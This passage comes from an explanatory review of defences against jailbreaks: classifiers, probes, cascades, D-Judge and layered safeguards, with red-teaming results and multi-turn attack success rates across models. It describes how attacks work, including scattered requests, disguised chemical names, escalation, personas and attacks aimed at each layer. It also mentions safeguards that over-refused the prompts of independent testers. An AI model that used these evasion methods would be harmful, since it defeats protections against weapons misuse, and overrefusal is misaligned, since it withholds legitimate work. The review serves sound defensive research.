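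They then built a usable version for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, a longer permitted list and new cut-offs. It raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The increase in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. The output check can stop a reply partway through, but this is only useful if the harmful part has not yet appeared. It stopped the reply too late in 117 of 10,000 replies to jailbreak prompts.

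In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web article on the same research, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody answered all eight in the first five days, but four participants had by the end, and the company judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that they averaged 50. The test favoured the attackers because they received automatic feedback on whether each answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic did not patch the classifiers during the week.

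An external safeguard also adds components that can fail. In the prototype exercise, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error outside the output classifier. The classifier had correctly flagged the reply, but the error let up to 128 more tokens through.

### Reading replies together with requests

Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that get past safeguards that check inputs and outputs separately. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material, so the input looks innocent, and leaves the model to put them together. In an obfuscation attack, the model disguises its reply, for instance by replacing the names of chemicals with everyday words. A reply that seems to be about food flavourings can be recognised as harmful only alongside the message that gave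 those words another meaning, which may be many turns back in a long conversation.

Such disguises also make the model less accurate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore get bad advice. Cunningham and colleagues are not very reassured by this, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

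The remedy was the exchange classifier, which first scores the prompt alone, then scores the growing reply every few tokens with the conversation as context. The existing input classifier worked well in this role without special training, but it was larger than the old output classifier, so using it on replies took about 50% more compute than the old pair of input and output classifiers.

### The two-stage cascade

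Almost all traffic is harmless, so running the best classifier on every exchange wastes most of the computation. In a cascade, a classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because a flagged exchange only gets a second check, which the user doesn't notice. In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage sent about one exchange in ten to the second, and the complete system refused about 4 in 10,000.

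The saving is easy to work out. Let the cost of running the second-stage classifier on all traffic be 1. The first-stage classifier costs about a third as much and runs on everything, while the second runs on 10% of exchanges:

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

The cascade therefore uses 43% as much compute as the second-stage classifier alone, and the first stage accounts for 0.33/0.43, or 77%, of that. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger, 5.4-fold reduction from the original exchange classifier, because they also switched to newer models and a more efficient pipeline. They attribute a threefold reduction to the new second-stage classifier alone. Multiplying that by the cascade's factor of 2.3 gives nearly 7, so their rounded figures aren't quite consistent.

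A cascade also gives the attacker a weaker target. A prompt that scores low at the first stage never reaches the stronger classifier, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in 2025. In the version with two language models, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues addressed this by setting the first stage's cut-off low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from their internal red-teaming. This protects against attacks similar to those examples.

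### Linear probes

With 77% of the cost in the first stage, the obvious next step was to make that stage cheaper. A linear probe does this by reusing the activations, the lists of numbers that every layer of the guarded model has already produced for each token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p<sub>*t*</sub> = σ( W<sup>⊤</sup>ψ<sub>*t*</sub> + *b* ).

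ψ<sub>*t*</sub> is the list of activations at token *t*, joined across all layers. W is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. As in the RLHF formula, σ turns the total into a probability, here the probability that the exchange is harmful. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, this takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A small external classifier with four billion parameters takes about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

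Probes also address the objection that a filter is less able to interpret requests than the model it guards. If the model has decoded a disguised request, its activations should contain signs of the decoded meaning that a probe can detect.

A probe's score jumps about from one token to the next, and a single high score could stop a harmless reply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore train it on the average over a sliding window of the last *M* tokens:

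z̄<sub>*t*</sub> = (1/*M*) Σ<sub>*k*=0…*M*−1</sub> [ W<sup>⊤</sup>ψ<sub>*t*−*k*</sub> + *b* ].

Averaging scores over a window of about 16 tokens worked best. If one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −2, the probe without smoothing would put the probability of harm at σ(8), or 99.97%. The windowed average is (8 − 30)/16 = −1.375, which gives only 20%. Harmful content has to produce high scores over a stretch of text to reach a high average. The deployed system instead uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it then has to store only one number.

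They also changed the loss. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but many harmful exchanges begin innocently. If half the examples with a certain opening turn harmful later, a loss that counts every token equally pushes the probe towards 50% during the opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

w<sub>*t*</sub> = exp(z̄<sub>*t*</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>*t*′</sub> exp(z̄<sub>*t*′</sub>/τ),

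with τ = 1. If an exchange had only two positions, with averages of −3 and 2, the first would get 0.7% of the weight and the second 99.3%. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless at almost no cost, provided that it gives a high score once the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting concentrates the penalty on the most confident false alarm. Gradual escalation has the same shape as these examples, so the change seems well suited to it.

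On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the attack success rate against the best probe was about 1.4%, nearly as low as against the second-stage classifier, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and that classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two external classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for the two scores using the same data they tested on, which somewhat inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

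In the final system, a probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to an external classifier. For those, the decision depends on a combined score:

z<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 z<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 z<sub>classifier</sub>.

Since the probe uses almost no computation, the total falls from 0.43 to about 0.055 on the scale used for the cascade, the same nearly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, puts the added computation at roughly 1% of what the model uses, compared with 23.7% for the first system.

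Probes are partly external and partly built-in defences. A probe is external in that it does not affect what the model writes, and the provider can retrain it or switch it off without touching the model. But it depends on the model's internal representations, as circuit breakers do, although it only reads them and leaves the blocking to another part of the system. Each new model also needs a new probe. It is unclear whether being inside the model makes a probe safer. Anthropic argues that internal activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier cautioned that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they belong to the system being attacked.

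### Red-teaming the four designs

Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to attack each design with eight CBRN questions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack drew answers to at least six of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Because the amount of red-teaming varied, their main measure is the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

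| Design | Model guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
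| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

From the first two rows, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt. The rounded counts give 2.1, but the larger problem is that there were only 15 vulnerabilities, 13 in the other design and 2 in the exchange classifier. If the two designs were equally hard to break, each vulnerability would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up in the exchange classifier, which received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries. The chance of finding two or fewer there would then be about one in four.

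The same calculation gives a chance of about 0.11 for the cascade compared with the first design, and about 0.15 for the final system. The evidence for the general approach is stronger if the three newer designs are grouped together. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which gives a chance of about 0.045. Even that figure is too favourable, because it assumes that vulnerabilities are independent, and a skilled attacker may find several related ones.

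The conditions also changed between tests. The first design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this hardly affects the comparison because they believe robustness depends mainly on the classifier. Without that assumption, the change of model could confound the comparison. For the last two designs, they also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and replaced four of the eight questions. The higher reward and extra information should have helped the attackers, so the newer designs may be better than their counts suggest, but the new questions could have shifted the results in either direction.

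Universal jailbreaks, which get the model to answer all eight questions, are rarer. Participants found four against the first design, after 27 hours on average by their own estimates, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one against the cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak therefore sets a lower limit on the effort needed to find one, and a determined expert may still succeed.

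The same caution applies to the final system, which faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. One participant found a high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours, and nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight questions. This is better evidence about probes than the test on old exchanges, because the participants were attacking a system that contained the probe. But only the experts broke the cascade, and Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable attempt on the final system, which replaced it.

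Wrongful refusals fell by less than the 87% that Anthropic reports. That figure rests on a comparison by Cunningham and colleagues of the final system's 0.05% with the first paper's 0.38%. But the older number is an increase in refusals in a small sample of conversations, while the newer one is the share of all queries that the safeguard flagged during a month of real traffic. On the production figures in the table, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the final system refused slightly more than the cascade. However, it used an eighth of the cascade's compute while keeping refusals at about 500 per million queries. Some of those 500 were presumably real attacks, so the false positive rate is lower still.

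Participants in these exercises could hold multi-turn conversations, and Sharma and colleagues mention gradual escalation and decomposition among the methods their red-teamers used. But they do not count multi-turn attacks separately, so readers cannot tell from the totals whether the classifiers resist a long conversation as well as a single message.

### A narrow domain

All of these tests concern CBRN weapons. A classifier trained on CBRN rules is not trained to stop conversations about fraud or malicious software, so the model's own refusals would remain the main defence there unless the operator added another classifier. The narrow scope also partly explains why the safeguards refuse so little ordinary traffic. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the prototype's CBRN rules instead of the rules on chemical weapons alone, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74%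 of Claude.ai traffic, more than four times the 0.38-point increase in the narrower test.

Within the domain, Anthropic designed the safeguards to stop non-experts who need detailed answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. The company says they protect less well when a little help would be enough. A person who needs only one answer does not need a universal jailbreak, and in the prototype exercise nine reports contained substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions.

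Wider coverage has brought complaints that safeguards wrongly block prompts. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, independent testers could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic later loosened its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% fewer on cybersecurity.

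## The case for using both together

A classifier and the model's own refusals both act on conversations in the domain the classifier covers. The argument for keeping both is that each catches some of what the other misses. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, or the Swiss cheese model. Each layer has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, but the next layer usually covers them.

### How two leaky defences combine

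Forbidden help reaches the attacker only if the model complies and the safeguard then fails to stop it. The chance of this is

P(harm) = P(model complies) × P(safeguard misses | model complies),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the model complies with 25% of attacks. If the safeguard misses 5% of those, 0.25 × 0.05 = 1.25% of all attacks get through. If it misses 40% of them, 10% get through, eight times as many.

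A company can't use the safeguard's overall miss rate to predict which of these results it will get. Suppose 100 of 400 attacks beat the model, and the safeguard would miss 40 of the 400, or 10%. If only 5 of those 40 also beat the model, 1.25% of all attacks get through, because the model refuses the other 35. If all 40 beat the model, 10% get through. Testing the safeguard by itself would give a 10% miss rate in both cases.

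Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same quantity in terms of a correlation:

P(both fail) = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ √( p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) ).

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two failure rates on the same set of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between the failures. With rates of 25% and 10%, independent failures (ρ = 0) would let 2.5% of attacks through. The 1.25% case has a ρ of about −0.10 and the 10% case about 0.58, the highest value these two rates allow. People who recommend layers often multiply the failure rates, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this is correct only if the layers fail independently. Even when failures are positively correlated, the second layer still helps if it blocks anything the first lets through.

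Wrongful refusals add up when both defences are used, because a harmless request has to pass both. If the model refuses 2% of harmless requests and the safeguard blocks 1%, together they reject between 2% and 3%. The more their mistakes overlap, the fewer harmless requests they reject in total.

### One model with and without a safeguard

To find out what each defence contributes, researchers need to test one model against the same attacks under four conditions: with neither defence, with built-in resistance alone, with external safeguards alone, and with both. Sharma and colleagues' tests of constitutional classifiers cover three of the four.

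Sharma and colleagues ran an automated test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which already had refusal training, with and without the classifiers for chemical weapons. They took ten forbidden questions and disguised them with known jailbreak techniques, translations and ciphers. They dropped any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, and tested with 5,681 prompts whose techniques did not appear in the classifiers' training data. Each prompt counted as one attempt, which succeeded if the reply covered at least a quarter of the topics in a helpful-only model's answer, including at least two harmful ones.

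The attack success rate (ASR) was 86% without the classifiers and below 5% with them. By the formula, the classifiers missed fewer than 0.05/0.86, or about 6%, of the attacks that beat the model. They also required the extra computation and caused the small rise in refusals described in the last section, though the rise was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Refusal training alone stopped only 14% of attempts, but the test was difficult for it because many of the techniques came from published jailbreaks, which became well known because they worked on models with refusal training.

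In a second test, Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the prompts from their first red-teaming exercise and added one defence at a time.

| Defences in place | ASR | Share of the previous row's successes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% | – |
| Refusal training | about 14% | 88% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% | 14% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% | 25% |

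The rate starts low because participants had often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers, so even a model without defences did not answer the original questions. The test also used the prototype classifiers, which refused too many ordinary requests to be used in a product.

Both tests show that classifiers add a great deal to refusal training. Neither included a model with classifiers but no refusal training, so they don't measure how much the training still contributes once the classifiers are in place. Cunningham and colleagues' claim that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers would be much stronger with that measurement.

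### Misleading the attacker

Gong and colleagues made all four measurements for a different pair of defences: circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts harmful text inside the model, and their own D-Judge, an external system that does not block anything.

D-Judge exploits a weakness in automated multi-turn attacks. The attacking program can't tell for itself how well it is doing, so it asks a judge, usually another language model, to score each reply for harmfulness. It typically moves on to the next turn only when

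s<sub>*t*</sub> > max(s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>*t*−1</sub>),

that is, when the latest score beats all earlier ones. Otherwise it revises its message and tries again. D-Judge rewrites every reply before it leaves the provider, keeping the meaning but choosing words that the judge will score as more harmful. The program may then stop early, having wrongly concluded that it has succeeded, or it may build its next message on progress it hasn't made.

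To train the rewriter, Gong and colleagues generated more and less alarming versions of about 18,000 replies and ranked them with Llama Guard. They fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters to turn the less alarming versions into the more alarming ones, then refined it with direct preference optimisation. A separate model checks that the original reply and the rewrite imply each other. If the rewrite fails this check, the system tries again, up to five times.

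D-Judge reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-4o from 58.3% to 8.6% in a test of five multi-turn attacks with 159 harmful goals from HarmBench, counting success by goal. The best of three conventional guard models only reduced it to 40.4%, and two detectors that follow the whole dialogue left it at 50.2% and 54.2%. The experiment with circuit breakers used the same attacks on Llama-3-8B. The last column below shows the ASR that would remain with both defenses if their reductions multiplied.

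| Attack | No defence | Circuit breakers | D-Judge | Both | Both, if reductions multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 61.0% | 18.9% | 9.4% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| Chain of Attack | 59.5% | 23.4% | 14.5% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 23.9% | 14.9% | 3.8% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 32.9% | 15.0% | 14.5% | 0.6% | 6.6% |
| X-Teaming | 50.6% | 12.9% | 11.3% | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Average | 45.6% | 17.0% | 10.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

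Multiplying the effects of the two defences predicts an average attack success rate of 45.6% × (17.0/45.6) × (10.7/45.6) ≈ 4.0%. The measured rate was slightly lower, at 3.0%, so the two defences don't seem to fail on many of the same attacks. X-Teaming succeeded more often against the pair than multiplication predicts, but with 159 goals the difference is only three or four successes.

This is the most direct evidence that a trained defence and an external one work better together against multi-turn attacks. But it doesn't quite test the formula. If the model gives a harmful answer, D-Judge rewords it and passes it on, so it can only lower the chance that the model ever complies. A filter that blocks harmful answers would affect the formula's other factor.

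The protection also depends on the attacker trusting an automated judge. When Gong and colleagues stopped X-Teaming from ending early on a high score, its ASR against GPT-4o with D-Judge rose from 17.0% to 30.8%, compared with 73.0% without a defence. In a separate test with different scoring instructions, D-Judge cut X-Teaming's ASR from 51.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o as the judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% with GPT-5.4. A person who reads the replies would probably be harder to mislead than either model. Gong and colleagues also expect D-Judge to fail against attacks already perfected on other models.

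D-Judge also rewrites replies to harmless users, so they wait longer and may get worse answers. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers out of ten, GPT-4's score fell from 8.99 to 8.34 with D-Judge. Part of that drop may be an artefact of the grading, since D-Judge is designed to change how language models grade text. Scores barely changed on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions and doesn't use a language model as grader. The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and needs 1.5 attempts on average in ordinary conversations, which adds about 2.4 seconds to a 300-token reply.

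A more worrying drawback is that the rewriter is instructed to remove warnings and hedging. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, it turns a neutral description of how people infringe copyright into an instruction to do it, and the rewrite still passes the check on meaning. Neither benchmark measures how this would affect a reply about, say, medication.

### When layers fail together

Other studies have found layers whose failures overlap much more. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that approve or block AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database. Of 1,119 labelled actions, 560 should have been blocked. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% of these, and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same action in 1.3% of cases, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. For two language-model judges that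 each missed 10.5%, independent failures would have left 1.1% missed by both, but the actual figure was 5.2%.

Yang also found that a layer's accuracy alone is a poor indicator of what it adds. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

Refusal training and a classifier are probably more like two judges than like a judge and a list of rules, because both rely on language models. Anthropic, for example, fine-tuned its classifiers from Claude models to guard other Claude models. This is only an analogy, since Yang's cases were not jailbreaks and nobody adapted them to the defences. An overlap also doesn't prove that the judges share a flaw, because some cases are hard for any judge. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the overlap to such cases, depending on the method.

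Alotaibi and Ahmed studied jailbreaks directly, though with single prompts. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak refusals, and tuned an attack separately against each one. For every pair of safeguards, they compared which of 100 harmful requests got past each. As a baseline, they ran the same attack twice on the unprotected model, and the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a distinguishably higher correlation. Much of the overlap therefore seems to arise because some requests are easier to get answered whatever the defence.

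All seven safeguards together let through more attacks than the separate measurements predicted, wherever the data were good enough to tell. The combined system also refused 83% of harmless requests in the test, compared with a predicted 60%. Each adjustable safeguard was set to block only 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, but that rate did not hold for other harmless prompts. Operators who add layers should therefore measure how often the whole system refuses requests in their own traffic.

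Most of the seven safeguards barely reduced the attack's success rate. The exception was an eight-billion-parameter guard model, which cut it from 74% to 3%. A second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got through 19% of the time. The miss rate in the formula therefore depends partly on the attacker, and a rate measured against one attack can be badly wrong for another.

### Attacks aimed at the layers

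*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that an ordinary attack succeeded 0% of the time against a layered pipeline, while one aimed at the layers succeeded 71% of the time. This is the main objection to relying on layers, because an operator who had tried only the ordinary attack would have thought the system secure.

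Defenders can reply that the pipeline was weaker than a commercial one. It used small open-weight models, and its best filter was a general-purpose model prompted with a few examples, without the large-scale training behind constitutional classifiers. The 71% figure is also for an attacker who can find out which layer blocked each attempt. Without that information, the researchers prepared the attack on a different system, and it succeeded 33% of the time.

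In other respects the test favoured the defence, because the filters were allowed to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than a product's users would accept. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the same research, also reports vulnerabilities in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, so the problem isn't confined to small research systems.

Anthropic's red-teaming is a better reply, because participants were free to adapt to the layers and Cunningham and colleagues still recorded no universal jailbreak against the final system. McKenzie and colleagues object that a time-limited exercise could severely overestimate security. Experts did break Anthropic's earlier cascade, which supports this objection.

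Layers can also weaken an attack that they don't stop. The disguises that got past Anthropic's older classifiers made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate. Similarly, McKenzie and colleagues' attack worked less well on the bare model than the ordinary attack did, because the changes needed to get past the filters interfered with the rest of the attack. An attacker who tailors a message to one defence may therefore do worse against the other, which lowers the correlation between the two defences' failures. This is probably the best reason to expect two defences to work better than the stronger one alone, although the 71% figure shows that the effect can be modest.

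McKenzie and colleagues still consider defence in depth sound, and their most important recommendation for building it is to hide which layer blocked a request. Refusals should look alike and take the same time whether they come from the model or a filter. For example, the operator can have the model write the refusal when a filter blocks a request, and can still run the blocked request through the remaining stages. On a service that blocks 0.05% of traffic, the extra computation would be negligible. However, honest users whose requests are wrongly blocked will find it harder to work out why.

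They also advise providers to keep their filter models and any closely related models private, and to train the filters on data that outsiders don't have. Otherwise attackers can practise on a copy. A deployer that uses a public guard model can't follow this advice unless it trains the model further on private data.

Finally, they recommend testing the complete system against attacks designed for several layers. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) makes this kind of comparison across companies, ranking four leading models by the cost of reliably breaking their safeguards. The formula is a reason for providers to record the model's hidden reply in their own tests, as well as the final outcome of each attack. They can then see how often the model complied and how often the safeguard missed those cases, and work on the weaker of the two.

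## How much models differ under multi-turn attack

The first factor in that formula, the chance that the model complies, differs greatly between models. The widest comparison of closed models, which customers can use only through a provider's servers, is Cisco's May 2026 study. Conley and Chang tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and their multi-turn attacks succeeded 7.89% of the time against the most resistant model and 88.30% against the least resistant. If a safeguard missed 5% of the attacks that beat the model, about 0.4% of all attacks would get through on the most resistant model and 4.4% on the least resistant.

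### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

Each model received the same 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 across all models. The multi-turn test had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. Claude Opus 4.5's multi-turn attack success rate (ASR) of 11.16% is therefore about 52 successes in 466 attacks.

Cisco's testing system had already marked each attempt as a success or a failure, depending on whether the attacker achieved the objective. Conley and Chang counted these marks without rechecking them. They don't report how many marks came from people and how many from automated judges, or how often the judges agreed.

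| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning looked equally weak on single prompts, but under multi-turn attack Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models and Grok the highest, a gap of 80 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were also nearly tied on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks worked more than twice as often on GPT-5.4. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano had multi-turn rates of about 12%, half that of GPT-5.4.

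Amazon's three Nova models all resisted attacks better in conversation than on single prompts. For Nova Lite and Nova Micro, the attack success rate fell from about 64% to about 30%. Extra turns should not make an attacker less successful, because the attacker could open with a prompt that works by itself. The likely reason for the drop is that the two tests use different material. Conley and Chang break down the single-prompt results by content such as hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, and the multi-turn results by content such as murder, branded content and attempts to extract the system prompt. The change from one column to the other therefore reflects different content and techniques as well as the extra turns, but comparisons between models within a column do not have this problem.

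A model's overall attack success rate also depends on the mix of content tested. Across all 15 models, multi-turn attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time when they were about bomb threats and 61.33% when they were about murder. The overall rate averages over many such categories, and some, such as branded content, are far less dangerous than the weapons questions used to test constitutional classifiers.

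### The effect of a reasoning setting

xAI offers Grok 4.1 Fast with or without reasoning. In Cisco's test, turning reasoning on lowered the multi-turn ASR by 44.83 points. That is more than the 36 points that still separated Grok with reasoning from Nova 2 Lite, the most resistant model in the study. On single prompts, the same setting made a difference of only 10 points.

A result like this would follow from OpenAI's argument for deliberative alignment, since a model that reasons first has a chance to work out where a series of requests is heading. But Conley and Chang compared only one such pair and did not investigate the cause. They recommend that providers publish the safety effects of such settings, because customers often can't see which setting a product's deployer chose.

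*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) found a similar difference between two versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. For each of 100 harmful goals, an automated attacker explored several branching conversations, and the attack counted as a success if any branch worked. The ASR was 97% for the standard version and 42% for the reasoning version. Successful attacks took an average of 1.6 turns against the standard version and 17.2 against the reasoning version.

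Young treats the two as one model with reasoning on or off, but Moonshot AI released them as separate models, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. The attacker may also have stopped attacking the reasoning version sooner than other resistant models. It sent that version 2,804 queries, compared with 8,038 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which had a much higher ASR of 78%.

Young also cites two results that suggest reasoning can make models less safe. An attack aimed at a model's visible reasoning cut refusals from 98% to below 2%, and in one study large reasoning models became safer with reasoning switched off. Reasoning probably helps against general multi-turn attacks, but much less against attacks that target the reasoning itself.

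### Differences between models and between strategies

Cisco used the same five strategies in both of its studies. Averaged over the 15 closed models, gradual escalation was the least successful, at 20.04%, and persona adoption was the most successful, at 29.89%. For each strategy, the gap between the most and least resistant models was between 79.51 and 89.25 percentage points.

This comparison exaggerates the contrast because it compares averages over 15 models with the two most extreme models. Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models allows a fairer comparison, since it gives a rate for each model under each strategy. Chang and colleagues sent each model 1,024 single prompts, then used the five strategies in conversations about 96 harmful goals.

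| Open-weight model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Lowest and highest ASR by strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15.33% | 25.86% | 19.80–32.56% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | 6.35% | 39.66% | 36.40–43.26% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu AI) | 7.42% | 48.36% | 46.34–50.32% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.35% | 54.20% | 49.13–60.71% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 18.07% | 79.65% | 71.48–86.91% |
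| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 12.70% | 86.18% | 81.75–89.33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 16.70% | 87.02% | 81.82–91.33% |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | 21.97% | 92.78% | 89.15–95.00% |

The ASR depended more on the model than on the attack strategy. Changing the strategy used against a given model moved the ASR by 4 to 15 points, while changing the model under a given strategy moved it by 57 to 73 points. No strategy worked best against every model. Persona adoption had the highest average ASR against the closed models and the lowest against the open-weight ones. A deployer who blocks only one kind of attack therefore leaves the attacker with others that work about as well.

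Attacks succeeded more often in multi-turn conversations than with single prompts on all eight open-weight models. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as two to ten times, but their figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4.

They credit Gemma's low multi-turn rate to Google's attention to safety. But this Gemma has only one billion parameters, by far the fewest of the eight. It may have been too weak to follow the attack, like GPT-3.5 in Gibbs and colleagues' tests, or to write a useful answer. In Young's study, attacks on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 succeeded for all 100 goals. The two studies used different attacks, so this isn't conclusive, but it makes careful safety training a less convincing explanation. Size alone doesn't predict resistance either, since the correlation between size and ASR across Young's ten models was close to zero.

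### Agreement between studies

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026, *Nature Communications*) also found that models vary very widely in how well they resist multi-turn attacks. Four AI models attacked nine others in ten-turn conversations, using 70 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if a reply earned the highest harm score, reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

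| Model attacked | Requests with a top-scoring harmful reply, out of 70 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 | 2.86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 32.86% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 34.29% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 61.43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 | 71.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 90% |

The study's headline success rate of 97.14% doesn't show these differences. A request counts as a success if any attacker got a top-scoring reply from any of the nine models, so one weak model is enough to produce a high rate.

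As in Cisco's results, Claude models are among the most resistant, OpenAI's rank behind them, and Gemini and DeepSeek models do badly. The Llama results differ. Llama 3.1 70B was far more resistant than DeepSeek-V3 in this study, whereas Cisco found Llama 3.3 70B slightly weaker than DeepSeek V3.1. The two studies tested different versions, but a model's place in one ranking still may not hold in another.

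These results also show that reasoning is not enough to make a model resistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a reasoning model, capable enough that Hagendorff and colleagues also used it as an attacker, but it complied with more than twice as many requests as Llama 3.1 70B, which does not reason before answering.

The actual rates depend heavily on the attacker. GPT-OSS 20B had an ASR of 39.66% in Cisco's open-weight study and 78% in Young's, while DeepSeek V3.1 had 79.65% and 99%. Young's attacker was a much stronger model and could try several branches per goal. GPT-OSS was more resistant than DeepSeek in both studies, but a company that had read only Cisco's report would have expected about half the ASR that Young found for it.

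### The reliability of Cisco's rates

Cisco's researchers chose prompts for broad coverage and a high success rate, and they deliberately included hard ones on sensitive subjects such as violence and self-harm. The resulting attack success rates therefore don't estimate how often real users jailbreak these models. The selection may also have affected the ranking. If the researchers chose prompts for their success against particular models, those models would look worse than others with similar defences.

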